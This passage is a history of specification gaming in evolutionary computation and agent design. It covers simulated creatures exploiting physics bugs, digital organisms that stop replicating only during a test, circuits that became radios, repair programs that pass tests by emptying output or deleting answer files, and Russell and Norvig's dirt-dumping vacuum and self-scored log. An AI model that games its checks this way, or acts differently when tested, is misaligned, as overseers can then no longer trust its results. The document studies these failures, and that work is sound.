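| Twitching to swim | A general warning about energy leaks and round-off errors | Euler's method and the rapid twitching |
| Knocking corners together to jump | The same general warning | The collision fault and its effect |

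The two accounts are consistent. The graphics paper describes a more accurate integration method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step, as one would expect after trouble with Euler's method. In the same paper, Sims wrote that creatures "will inevitably" find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, a sentence Hayles quotes at length in *The Power of Simulation*. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. He evidently expected such exploits in 1994, but he did not think they needed their own section, and the papers give no examples of a creature that exploited an energy leak.

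Other parts of the 1994 scores look like repairs too. The swimming score used the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming straight beat swimming in circles. It also gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that one initial push would not be enough. The paper gives only the finished formula, so it is unclear whether Sims added these terms after watching creatures circle and coast or thought of them in advance.

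Hayles describes another exploit that neither 1994 paper mentions, in which creatures grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves. She attributes it to a bug in how the simulator handled momentum. It could be a version of the collision fault, or something she saw among Sims's outtakes. Her account supports the later recollection that creatures could propel themselves this way.

### Programs that stopped copying during a test

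Lehman and colleagues report that the computer scientist Charles Ofria used digital organisms much like Ray's to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. In his system, an organism could run its code faster, and so reproduce faster, by performing certain tasks. It could also evolve to be robust, so that mutations did it less harm. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he decided to stop the organisms from getting any faster.

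Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation, move the mutant to an isolated test environment and measure how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This resembles the "death penalty" other researchers used to enforce constraints, except that Ofria measured the violation outside the environment where the organisms lived.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved code that stopped replicating on those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce, then copied themselves faster than their parents had once back in the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator. Over many generations, the test deleted mutants that kept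 replicating and spared those that happened to halt on its inputs, so the behaviour evolved without any organism needing a notion of a test.

The obvious fix was to give the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising. The organisms could no longer tell the environments apart, but some used the random inputs to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking ordinary in the test, and if it passed, it could use the faster rate in the main population.

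Testing each mutant more times would have caught most organisms that performed the task often, but could have missed those that performed it rarely. Suppose that an organism performs a task with probability $p$ and that the task doubles its speed. It passes $k$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^k$ and then runs at an average of $1+p$ times its old speed. Ten tests would catch all but about one in a thousand organisms with $p=0.5$. But an organism with $p=0.01$ would pass all ten about 90 per cent of the time, and selection could still act on its 1 per cent gain in speed.

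In his final fix, Ofria stopped using a separate test to predict behaviour. Instead, the system tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removed, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because organisms could no longer benefit from replicating slowly in a separate test.

Some programs run well only because they borrow a neighbour's code, and others slow down only when they are tested. These are similar achievements. Ray built his reputation in the field on the borrowed code. Ofria had to eliminate the slowdown before he could run his experiment, and the story reached general readers only in the 2018 collection. If he had been studying how organisms evade predators, he might have published the slowdown as a result and kept the test unchanged.

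### Whether a falling tower is creative

Lehman and colleagues call all these results creative. They use what they call the standard definition, under which creativity "requires inventing something both original (i.e., novel) and effective (i.e., functional)". They point out that natural evolution has produced things no engineer can match, and that people would call a person who invented them creative. Since evolution in a computer also relies on variation and selection, they think the word applies there too.

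The definition does not specify who decides what counts as effective. For nature, Lehman and colleagues refer to the "sieve of reproduction", by which a wing is effective if its owners leave offspring. Tierra's parasites meet that standard because they produced more copies of themselves. Sims's towers also left offspring, but only because his program copied whatever scored highest on a formula for average ground velocity. Sims was about to change that formula because it had produced towers.

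If a result is effective whenever it scores well, the tower is effective, and so is the swimmer that draws energy from integration errors. But then every loophole is effective by definition, and calling one creative adds only that it is new. If a result must do what the designer wanted, the tower fails, because Sims wanted creatures that moved themselves along. That standard matches how engineers talk, but it cannot be applied to Tierra, because Ray had no task in mind.

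Lehman and colleagues partly answer this with a comparison to lawyers. People often call a lawyer creative for finding a subtle loophole, even though it defeats the purpose of the law. This is a fair point about ordinary language, but the lawyer's loophole is effective because it serves a client who wants it, and nobody wanted the tower. The lawyer has also understood the law's purpose well enough to avoid it, whereas a genetic algorithm had no information about Sims's purpose beyond the score.

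The other half of the definition is also a problem. Tall objects tend to fall over, so it is hard to call the tower's method original, even if it surprised Sims. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once one knows it. They are right that this makes people underrate a researcher's surprise. But that surprise doesn't show that the result was original, because a designer can be surprised by something quite ordinary that he forgot to rule out.

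Sims's contest for the artificial-life workshop, in which pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube, shows his own standard for an acceptable strategy. A tall creature could win by toppling onto the cube, which Sims called "inelegant". He therefore let bodies settle first, as in the walking test, and placed each creature behind a sloping plane so that taller ones had to start farther back. Yet his list of successful strategies includes creatures that reached out while falling forward to land on top of the cube. He apparently accepted falling if the creature did something else as well. Sims does not mention cheating in either of his 1994 papers. Hayles observes that a designer's intentions, otherwise implicit in the fitness criteria, become explicit when he steps in to encourage "interesting" evolution and prohibit the inelegant kind.

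### Surprise as a test

By the late 1990s some people in artificial life thought their colleagues were too easily impressed by unexpected behavior. Ronald and colleagues wrote that when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer starts debugging, but when a society of simulated agents does so, artificial-life researchers may record "emergent behavior" without always looking for the cause. They warned that using the term this way would devalue it and bring the work into disrepute.

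"Design, Observation, Surprise! A Test of Emergence" (1999) proposed a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also relies on a human judge. The test has three conditions. First, the designer must have described local interactions between components in one language, $L_1$. Second, an observer who fully knows that design must describe the behaviour of the whole in a different language, $L_2$. Third, the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour must not be obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. Because people are easily surprised, the test depends on how hard it is to work out how the two descriptions are connected, and so on how long the surprise lasts.

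They applied the test to four published cases. Simulated wasps, which place bricks according to the few bricks around them, passed because their nests look so much like real ones. Langton's ant also passed. It turns left or right according to the colour of each square it lands on, then repaints the square, and after thousands of moves it starts to build a repeating track that goes on indefinitely. A wall-following robot failed because anyone who knew it had one routine for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles could predict its behaviour. Reynolds's simulated birds had passed in 1987 but arguably no longer did, because their wide use in computer graphics had made them less surprising.

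The birds' rules had not changed, so a behaviour can apparently stop being emergent as observers get used to it. Ronald and colleagues accept this and say that the diagnosis of emergence depends on the observer's sophistication. Anyone who thinks emergence is a property of the system itself will find this hard to accept.

The test also doesn't clearly classify exploits. Sims knew his simulator's rules, described the swimmers in terms of speed and strokes, and was presumably surprised. But the second condition requires an observer who is fully aware of the design. If the design means the physics Sims intended, he met that condition and the twitching counts as emergent. If it means the code as it ran, he did not, because he did not yet understand what Euler's method would do at high frequencies. Once he understood it, most of the surprise would have gone. On the second reading, the test separates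 the ant's track, which puzzles even people who know every rule, from a bug, which puzzles them only until they find it. Ronald and colleagues wanted this distinction, but a researcher can apply it only after debugging.

Other researchers tried to replace the observer's judgement with a measurement. Channon applied statistics devised by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard to his own evolving system, Geb. They classified Geb's evolution as unbounded, and he reported that it was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. He then argued that "the most prudent course of action is to look for weaknesses in the test", and found two. *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"* (2014) still cites the surprise test, and argues that recognising emergence in genetic programming and studying its causes could help that field move forward.

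Treating surprise as a result had advantages. It led to a published account of Tierra's parasites that readers could follow instruction by instruction, whereas Sims, who regarded his twitching swimmers as a debugging matter, left only a general warning. It also encouraged researchers to see that selection acts on everything that affects reproduction, including neighbours' code and the experimenter's tests. An engineer who fixes a formula and moves on can easily miss this. But praise for evolution's inventiveness drew attention away from the person who had chosen the score, the physics and the inputs. Researchers also did not distinguish harmless surprises from ones that would matter outside a computer, since nothing in these worlds could hurt anyone.

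In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) took up that last problem by asking what would happen if companies sold such systems. Conventional engineering aims for "unsurprise", so a mail cart that follows a painted line should do exactly what its designer expects. Evolved robots offer at best "unsurprising surprise", in which the designer expects the machine to work but cannot fully explain how it does so. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors. In tests, it removes 72 per cent of the items it finds. The company president is ready to pay for it, and the engineer, who is amazed that it works at all, does not say so.

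Ronald and Sipper concluded that products built this way need extremely rigorous testing, because no theory sets limits on what they might do. They mention handwriting recognisers that developed faults after going on sale and anti-lock brakes that failed dangerously, and say that in some applications a hard look at the testing "may save lives". They also note that designers usually write an evolved robot's fitness function in $L_2$, the language of observed behaviour, while the robot works in $L_1$, the language of sensor readings and motor commands. A loophole can arise in that gap, but they worried that a machine might perform worse in use than in testing. They did not consider one that does well on the test by the wrong means, such as the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's footnote, which brings in its own dirt and could have beaten 72 per cent.

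## Circuits, simulators and test suites whose defects evolution found, 1996 to 2015

Ronald and Sipper worried in 2001 that an evolved machine might do worse in use than in testing. Engineers who evolved circuits and robot controllers already knew this problem, because their candidates had to work outside the simulator or test bench. When a candidate scored well by a trick, many engineers concluded that the model or the tests had a gap they should fix. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging" and argue that it can advance a research programme by revealing faults that would otherwise stay hidden.

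Whether something is a defect depends on what the engineer wanted. For example, one of the best-known evolved circuits of the 1990s relied on effects that chip designers normally try to suppress, and the engineer who evolved it was delighted.

### A tone detector in the corner of a chip

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, tested every candidate circuit on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells can be rewired by software, instead of in a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the task. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could time the pulses, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, and the waves' periods are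 roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the wiring and function of the 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The equipment fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured $i_t$, the total output voltage over burst $t$. With $S_1$ for the 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ for the 10 kHz bursts, the fitness was proportional to

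$$\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1}i_t-k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}}i_t\,\right|$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by less than one per cent, but the experiment depended on that difference. When Thompson set both to 1, a circuit that copied its input to its output got a small positive score, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search got stuck on copying, so Thompson chose values that gave copying a score of zero. This was a stuck search and not a loophole, because a working detector would have scored much higher than a copier.

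The best of the first fifty random circuits produced a steady 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then used a program to find which cells the circuit needed. The program picked a cell, held its output constant and tested the circuit again, keeping the change if performance did not drop. This left 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. Holding the output of one such cell constant made the circuit perform much worse, even though no neighbour took that output as an input. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

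The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C during the run, and the circuit worked throughout that range. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones.

He suspected that the circuit depended on the individual chip too, since no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He tested this by moving the final population to a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

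Thompson had deliberately left all these physical effects available. To design such a circuit on paper, a person would have to solve equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon. Designers avoid this by dividing a circuit into modules, limiting how the modules affect one another and synchronizing them with a clock, but these restrictions exclude most of what the silicon can do. An evolutionary search doesn't need them because it only compares measured performance. Thompson thought his circuit probably used much less silicon than a human design would, though he conceded that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

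Thompson had asked for a tone detector and got one, so by his own standards there was no loophole. For a manufacturer that needed the circuit to work outdoors in winter, there would have been one. Thompson's solution was to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would then have to tolerate these differences to score well, but it could still use any physical property of the chips.

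### The oscillator that was a radio

In another hardware experiment, part of the winning circuit's signal came from elsewhere in the room. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe how Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted 25,000 cycles a second from ten transistors and no capacitors. Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, and a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. His formula, for frequencies above 60 Hz, was

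$$a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\bigl(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, and $k$ a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so an unsteady output scores less. At 60 Hz or below, the circuit scored only $a$. Layzell chose that cut-off to avoid mistaking the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity for oscillation.

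Ten of his twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits, when viewed on an oscilloscope, had a weak output whose frequency changed rapidly. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test for the circuits to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

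Layzell had blocked the mains hum but overlooked the signals from the computers. A steady oscillator at the target frequency with an output of 100 millivolts, the lowest among his successes, would normally have outscored an amplifier producing 50 millivolts. Some of these searches may therefore have been stuck at the stage the reward for noise was meant to get them past. A longer test would have exposed the radios, but it would not have made the search easier to start.

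Some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Layzell replaced the transistors in one circuit with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent.

Bird and Layzell presented the radio as a scientific result. The search had built a sensor that nobody had specified, and they compared this to the evolution of mammals' ear bones from the jaw bones of earlier animals. They knew of only one earlier device like the radio, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They argued that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences to include, and nobody simulating an oscillator would think to include a nearby computer. *Towards Epistemically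 Autonomous Robots* (2003), which they wrote with Andy Webster and Phil Husbands, presented the radio as a step towards interactive art.

### Making a simulator's quirks unreliable

Testing on real hardware is slow. Teaching a small wheeled robot, the Khepera, to avoid collisions took 100 generations and 65 hours. Most researchers who evolved robot controllers therefore wanted to use simulators, but controllers that worked in simulation often failed on the robot. Researchers called this mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap.

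In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random noise to a simulator could narrow the gap between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on a real robot. They measured how a Khepera robot's sensors and motors behaved and built a simulator from the results. They then evolved controllers with no noise, the measured amount, and twice that amount. At each noise level, they ran evolution five times for avoiding obstacles and five times for approaching a lamp. They loaded the resulting controllers into the robot and scored each out of ten on how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

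| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, approaching a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each average covers only five controllers, but the measured level did best on both tasks.

One noise-free controller shows what went wrong. A simulated robot without noise responds in exactly the same way each time it meets the same situation, and this one circled the room indefinitely by turning through exactly ninety degrees at each wall. It scored well. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit, and because its controller ignored the sensors on one side, it hit things. (Jakobi and his colleagues had chosen their fitness formula partly to discourage turning in one direction only, but four of the five noise-free controllers for this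 task did it anyway.)

Too much noise in the simulator caused a similar failure. One lamp-seeking controller drove each wheel from a light sensor on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors gave readings too low to drive the wheels forward together. In the simulator with doubled noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings high enough at once, and the robot moved ahead. Without those fluctuations, the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

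*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) explains why adding noise is not enough. If the noise is the same in every trial, a controller can depend on it like any other feature of the simulator. Jakobi proposed changing the simulator from one trial to the next. The designer first lists the interactions between robot and world that the task needs, models them roughly, and varies them a little so that controllers have to tolerate errors in the model. The rest of the simulator consists of artefacts, which are there only because the program needs some value. The designer varies these so much that a controller can do well consistently only by ignoring them.

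His test was a T-shaped maze. The robot drove along a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. Jakobi's simulator treated the maze as two separate corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the simulator moved it to the middle of the second and turned it to face the wall. That left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening, and a controller might have used the wall to recognise the junction. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in others. Each controller's score was an average over ten trials, so one that relied on the wall would have scored badly.

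The simulator needed only about 300 lines of code and ran the equivalent of 17 months of robot time in four hours. Jakobi then tried one of the evolved controllers in a real maze sixty times, in corridors of three widths, and the robot turned the right way every time.

The method works only on artefacts that the designer has noticed, and Jakobi calls identifying them the hardest part. Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. Like the integration errors behind Sims's twitching swimmers, this gave the creatures free energy. Cheney's group raised the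 minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the program set the time step. They could have randomised the time step in advance only if they had already suspected a problem with it.

Evolving controllers on a real robot prevents them from exploiting a simulator's flaws, but they can still come to depend on conditions in the laboratory. Researchers at Sussex had previously used a real robot with a camera to evolve controllers that moved towards a white triangle and not a white square. After about 36 hours of evolution, the controllers were right about 80 per cent of the time, but they failed if someone opened the blinds during the day. Some researchers compromised by starting evolution in simulation and finishing it on the robot. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, a 1998 paper by Lisa Meeden, recommends this as perhaps the best balance of speed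 and accuracy, but acknowledges that it reduces the problem without eliminating it.

Jakobi's remedy also applies outside robotics. In an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, simulated agents were supposed to learn during their lives which foods were poisonous. Lehman and colleagues recount that some of the best neural networks had almost no connections and ignored most sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so an agent could eat every other item without looking at any of them. Randomising the order removed this shortcut.

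### Feldt's aircraft brake

Robert Feldt, a Swedish computer engineer, made the defect report the basis of a method. In 1997 he used genetic programming to evolve software for a system that brakes aircraft as they land. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the program controls the braking pressure on two drums attached to it. The task is difficult because the same braking force affects light and heavy aircraft differently. In the specification he later published, the most energetic landing carries 88.1 million joules. To absorb that in the available 335 metres, the brake must pull with an average force of about 263 kilonewtons. The same force would slow the lightest aircraft, which weighs 4,000 kilograms, at about 6.7 times the acceleration of gravity, above the pilot's limit of 2.8.

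Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, and the calculation sometimes came out as zero, which the scoring treated as a perfectly gentle landing. In reality, such a force would have torn the aircraft apart.

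This account is incomplete, because an aircraft with no braking force should run off the end of the runway, and Feldt's published scoring penalizes that heavily. The zero presumably affected the calculated stress on the aircraft and cable but not the calculated stopping point.

Feldt (1998) used the brake for a different purpose. He evolved many versions of the same software, hoping they would fail on different inputs and could back one another up. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) proposed studying the failures themselves. He tested 400 evolved programs on the same 10,000 simulated landings and plotted the proportion of programs that failed at each combination of mass and speed.

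The resulting map raised questions that engineers could take to a client before anyone wrote the real software. Programs often slowed light, fast aircraft too sharply, probably because they made poor use of information about mass. Other failures clustered around the particular masses and speeds for which the specification gave a limit on the force at the hook, so Feldt suggested asking whether the client really wanted limits only at those points. No program ever exceeded the limit on the cable, and he noted that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. (Given the simulator's history with large forces, it would be wise to check its arithmetic before buying one.)

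Feldt argued that such questions were worth asking early because finding a defect in the field can take up to a thousand times as long as finding it while the requirements are still under discussion. He acknowledged that the failures might reflect genetic programming more than aircraft brakes. For instance, his programs had no memory, which human programmers would have used. Most projects also lack a simulator at such an early stage. Even so, Lehman and colleagues note that later researchers recognised his work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies optimisers to problems such as testing.

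### Patches that passed the tests

Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and ThanhVu Nguyen introduced GenProg in 2009 to repair faulty programs by evolution. It deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, and favours the variants that pass more tests. The tests should include at least one that the original program fails because of the bug, and others that check behaviour the repair must preserve.

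Lehman and colleagues tell three stories about it. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. For an output $y_1,\dots,y_m$, that means

$$y_1\leq y_2\leq\dots\leq y_m$$

GenProg made the sorting program always return an empty list. This passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order, and an empty list has no numbers out of order. A program that always returned the single number 7 would also have passed. The tests also needed to check that the output contained exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. People who write tests for human programmers rarely think to include this check, since no human would try to fix a sorting program by deleting the numbers.

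In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had accidentally deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks if the files were missing. Every other candidate then got full marks too, so the deletion gave that program no advantage, and the score became meaningless for the whole population.

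The third project limited each program's processor time to stop programs that would run forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases the researchers eventually got proper repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. The researchers discovered each trick because its result was absurd. A patch that passed the tests but removed an untested feature would not have looked absurd, and the stories don't show how common such patches were.

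### Counting the correct repairs

In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues returned to a well-known set of 105 bugs in large open-source programs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of these bugs in 2012. Qi and colleagues found that some of the original test scripts checked only a program's exit code, the number it returns to signal success or failure, and not its output. They corrected the checks, ran the patches again, and then read those that passed to see whether they fixed the bug.

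| Standard | Bugs repaired, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Passed the original checks | 55 |
| Passed the tests with correct output | 18 |
| Correct when a person read the patch | 2 |

The drop from 55 to 18 fits the defect-report view well, because the scripts were faulty and better scripts removed the false successes. The drop from 18 to 2 is harder to explain that way, because those patches gave the right output on every test. Most of the patches that Qi and colleagues examined did little more than delete functionality, and some introduced security vulnerabilities. To see how far deletion alone could go, they built Kali, a repair system that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

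Edward Smith, Earl Barr, Claire Le Goues and Yuriy Brun tested GenProg, which Le Goues had helped develop, and a related tool in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They used small programs that students had written for an introductory course, with two independent sets of tests for each assignment. The tools repaired a program using one set, and the researchers then measured the result on the other. This standard is weaker than a careful reading, because a wrong program can pass both sets, but nobody has to judge each patch by eye.

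The repairs were unlikely to help a program pass more of the independent tests. For programs that already passed most of them, the tools were as likely to make a passing test fail as to make a failing one pass. Patches were better when the tests used for the repair covered more of the program, which supports the advice to write better tests. But Smith and colleagues described the problem as overfitting, the usual machine learning term for a model that fits its training examples but does poorly on new ones. Any finite set of tests leaves room for overfitting, because a program could pass by storing the expected answers and returning nonsense for every other input.

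The students, who were novice programmers, also overfitted to the tests when they fixed their own code. By this measure, the tools did no worse than the students.

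## Textbook warnings about performance measures, 1989 to 2010

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), a standard textbook, describes a loophole in a performance measure. Russell and Norvig consider judging a vacuum-cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They then suggest a measure that also counts electricity and noise, and jokingly add a third that gives the highest marks to an agent that finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend. In a footnote to the joke, they warn that if the score is the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up.

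In the third edition, published in 2010, Russell and Norvig give the warning in the main text and describe a different trick, in which an agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. They also add a general rule to base the performance measure on what one wants in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave.

The warning probably moved from a footnote to the main text in the second edition, in 2003. Russell and Norvig write in its preface that they significantly rewrote every chapter, and its table of contents lists a "Performance measures" subsection that the first edition did not have. This evidence is circumstantial, and the only firm dates are 1995 for the footnote and 2010 for the main text. By 2003, more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition, so even the footnote had a large potential readership.

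The newer trick is harder to stop. Locking the door would cut off the supply of an agent that brings in dirt from outside, but an agent that reuses the dirt it has collected needs only some dirt to start with.

### Why dumping pays

Let $D_t$ be the weight of dirt on the floor after step $t$. The amount of dirt cleaned up is then

$$\sum_t \max(0,\,D_{t-1}-D_t)$$

This adds every fall in $D$ and ignores every rise. Suppose there is 1 kilogram of dirt on the floor at the start of an eight-hour shift and nobody else brings in more. A cleaner that never dumps its dirt scores 1 kilogram. One that dumps all of it and cleans it up again every ten minutes completes 48 cycles and scores 48 kilograms. A faster machine that took five minutes per cycle would score 96, but a faster machine that never dumped its dirt would still score 1.

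One fix is to subtract any dirt the agent dumps. The sum then becomes $D_0-D_T$, the dirt at the start minus the dirt at the end, and dumping gains nothing. But this measure ignores the hours in between, so a machine could leave the floor dirty all day and clean it just before the end of the shift. Russell and Norvig had already warned in 1995 that the timing of a measurement matters. They noted that measuring only the first hour gives the best scores to agents that start fast, even if they do little afterwards.

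In 2010 they suggest instead awarding one point for each clean square at each time step. They apply this measure to a world with two squares over 1,000 steps, in which the agent can move left, move right or suck up dirt. Suppose each square starts with one piece of dirt, and the agent can also drop a piece of dirt on its current square. An agent that never drops dirt cleans one square, moves, and cleans the other. An agent that exploits the extra action does the same, then repeatedly drops and sucks up the same piece of dirt until time runs out.

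| Agent | Pieces of dirt sucked up | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 1,998 |
| Dumper | 500 | 1,499 |

The dumper loses under the second measure because one of its squares is dirty about half the time. The honest agent, which is the simple one Russell and Norvig describe, has both squares clean after three steps but keeps moving back and forth for the remaining 997. They class it as rational because the measure does not penalize movement. With a penalty of one point per move, which they go on to suggest, this agent ends with 1,000 points, and one that stops when the floor is clean ends with 1,997.

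The programming exercises gave students little chance to notice that the performance measure was a bad one. Nineteen pages after the 1995 footnote, an exercise uses the measure that the footnote warns against. The agent gets 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses 1 point per action, and loses 1,000 if it is away from home when it turns itself off. This does no harm in the exercise, because the agent can only go forward, turn left or right, suck up dirt and turn off. If it could also drop dirt, again losing 1 point per action, it would gain a net 98 points each time it dropped a piece and sucked it up again.

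The most emphatic warning in the 1995 chapter is against cheating by the programmer. A student who writes both the agent and the simulator may be tempted to let the agent look at the simulator's record of the world instead of using its sensors. Russell and Norvig tell students in the main text to resist this "at all costs!"

### Why the judge has to be outside

In 1995, Russell and Norvig insisted on an objective performance measure "imposed by some authority" rather than asking the agent how well it had done. They argued that some agents could not answer and that others would delude themselves, as humans notoriously do when they decide they never really wanted something they failed to get.

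The 2010 edition explains that an agent that scored itself could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself that its performance was perfect. For example, a vacuum cleaner whose score is a number in its own log could skip cleaning and write the highest number the log will hold. The 2010 edition therefore defines the performance measure over states of the environment, explicitly not states of the agent.

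It is harder to keep the standard outside an agent that learns, because the agent needs feedback. In the 2010 chapter, a taxi-driving agent throws its passengers about and gets no tips. For the agent to learn that losing tips counts against it, the external standard has to mark part of what it perceives as a reward or a penalty. Learning from tips works if gentle driving is the only way to get them. A taxi that could add a tip to the fare without asking the passenger would receive the same signal as one that drove well. Russell and Norvig do not raise this possibility in the passage, but it is the same weakness as in the log, except that the number now arrives through a sensor.

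### What the rule takes for granted

The 2010 rule guards against a common mistake. A designer who wants a clean floor pictures a machine picking up dirt, and therefore rewards picking up dirt. Because the reward is for the activity, the agent can always earn more by making more dirt to pick up. Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning gives similar advice about rewards.

To follow the rule, designers have to be able to measure what they want. According to the 1995 footnote, finding out how clean a floor is "is more difficult than just weighing the dirt". Weighing the dirt takes one scale under the dust bag. Scoring the floor takes an observer who can see every square at every step, but the agent in the 2010 example perceives only the square it is on. This is easy in a simulation, because the program already stores the state of each square. In a real office, someone would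 have to install a camera. A ceiling camera could not see the dirt under the sofa, so that dirt would count as cleaned up and the designer would be rewarding the agent for a floor that only looks clean from above.

The designer also has to know what is wanted. Russell and Norvig point out that two agents can achieve the same average cleanliness in different ways, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by cleaning energetically and taking long breaks. On a floor of ten squares, the first might keep five clean all day, while the second keeps all ten clean for half the day and none for the other half, so both average five. Russell and Norvig compare this to choosing between an economy in which everyone is moderately poor and one in which some people have plenty and others very little, and leave the question of which is better to the reader as an exercise. A designer who adds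 up the clean squares over time rates the two agents equally, even without having considered that question.

Some of the book's own examples are doubtful by this standard. In the 1995 chapter's list of agents and their goals, an interactive English tutor's goal is to maximise the student's score on a test. The student presumably wants to learn English, but a tutoring program could raise the score by drilling the test questions, much as a repair program can pass a set of tests without fixing the bug.

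The rule would not have prevented many of the loopholes that researchers met. Sims scored his creatures on how fast they crossed the ground, which is a fact about the environment, but he also cared how they behaved, and he got towers that fell over. The organisers of the lens competition asked for a sharp image, which is also a result, and the rule does not cover the length of the lens. Measuring only the final result can also leave a search with no information to guide it, which is why Layzell rewarded noise as well as oscillation.

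### What reached the lecture slides

Lecturers who taught from the book often kept the example and dropped the warning. A 2004 slide from the National University of Singapore gives "amount of dirt cleaned up", time taken, electricity consumed and noise generated as possible performance measures for a vacuum cleaner. The same list appears in almost the same words in the University of Washington's *Agents & Environments*, from autumn 2006, and on a slide from California State University, Stanislaus, apparently from 2010, which suggests that the slides had a common source. None of the three mentions that an agent could make its own dirt.

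Combining the four quantities in that list would not necessarily stop the agent from dumping dirt and cleaning it up again. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for each kilogram of dirt it collects and loses 2 for the electricity used in a ten-minute cycle. If it dumps and recleans one kilogram per cycle, it gains 8 points each time, and the designer again has to find the right penalty weight.

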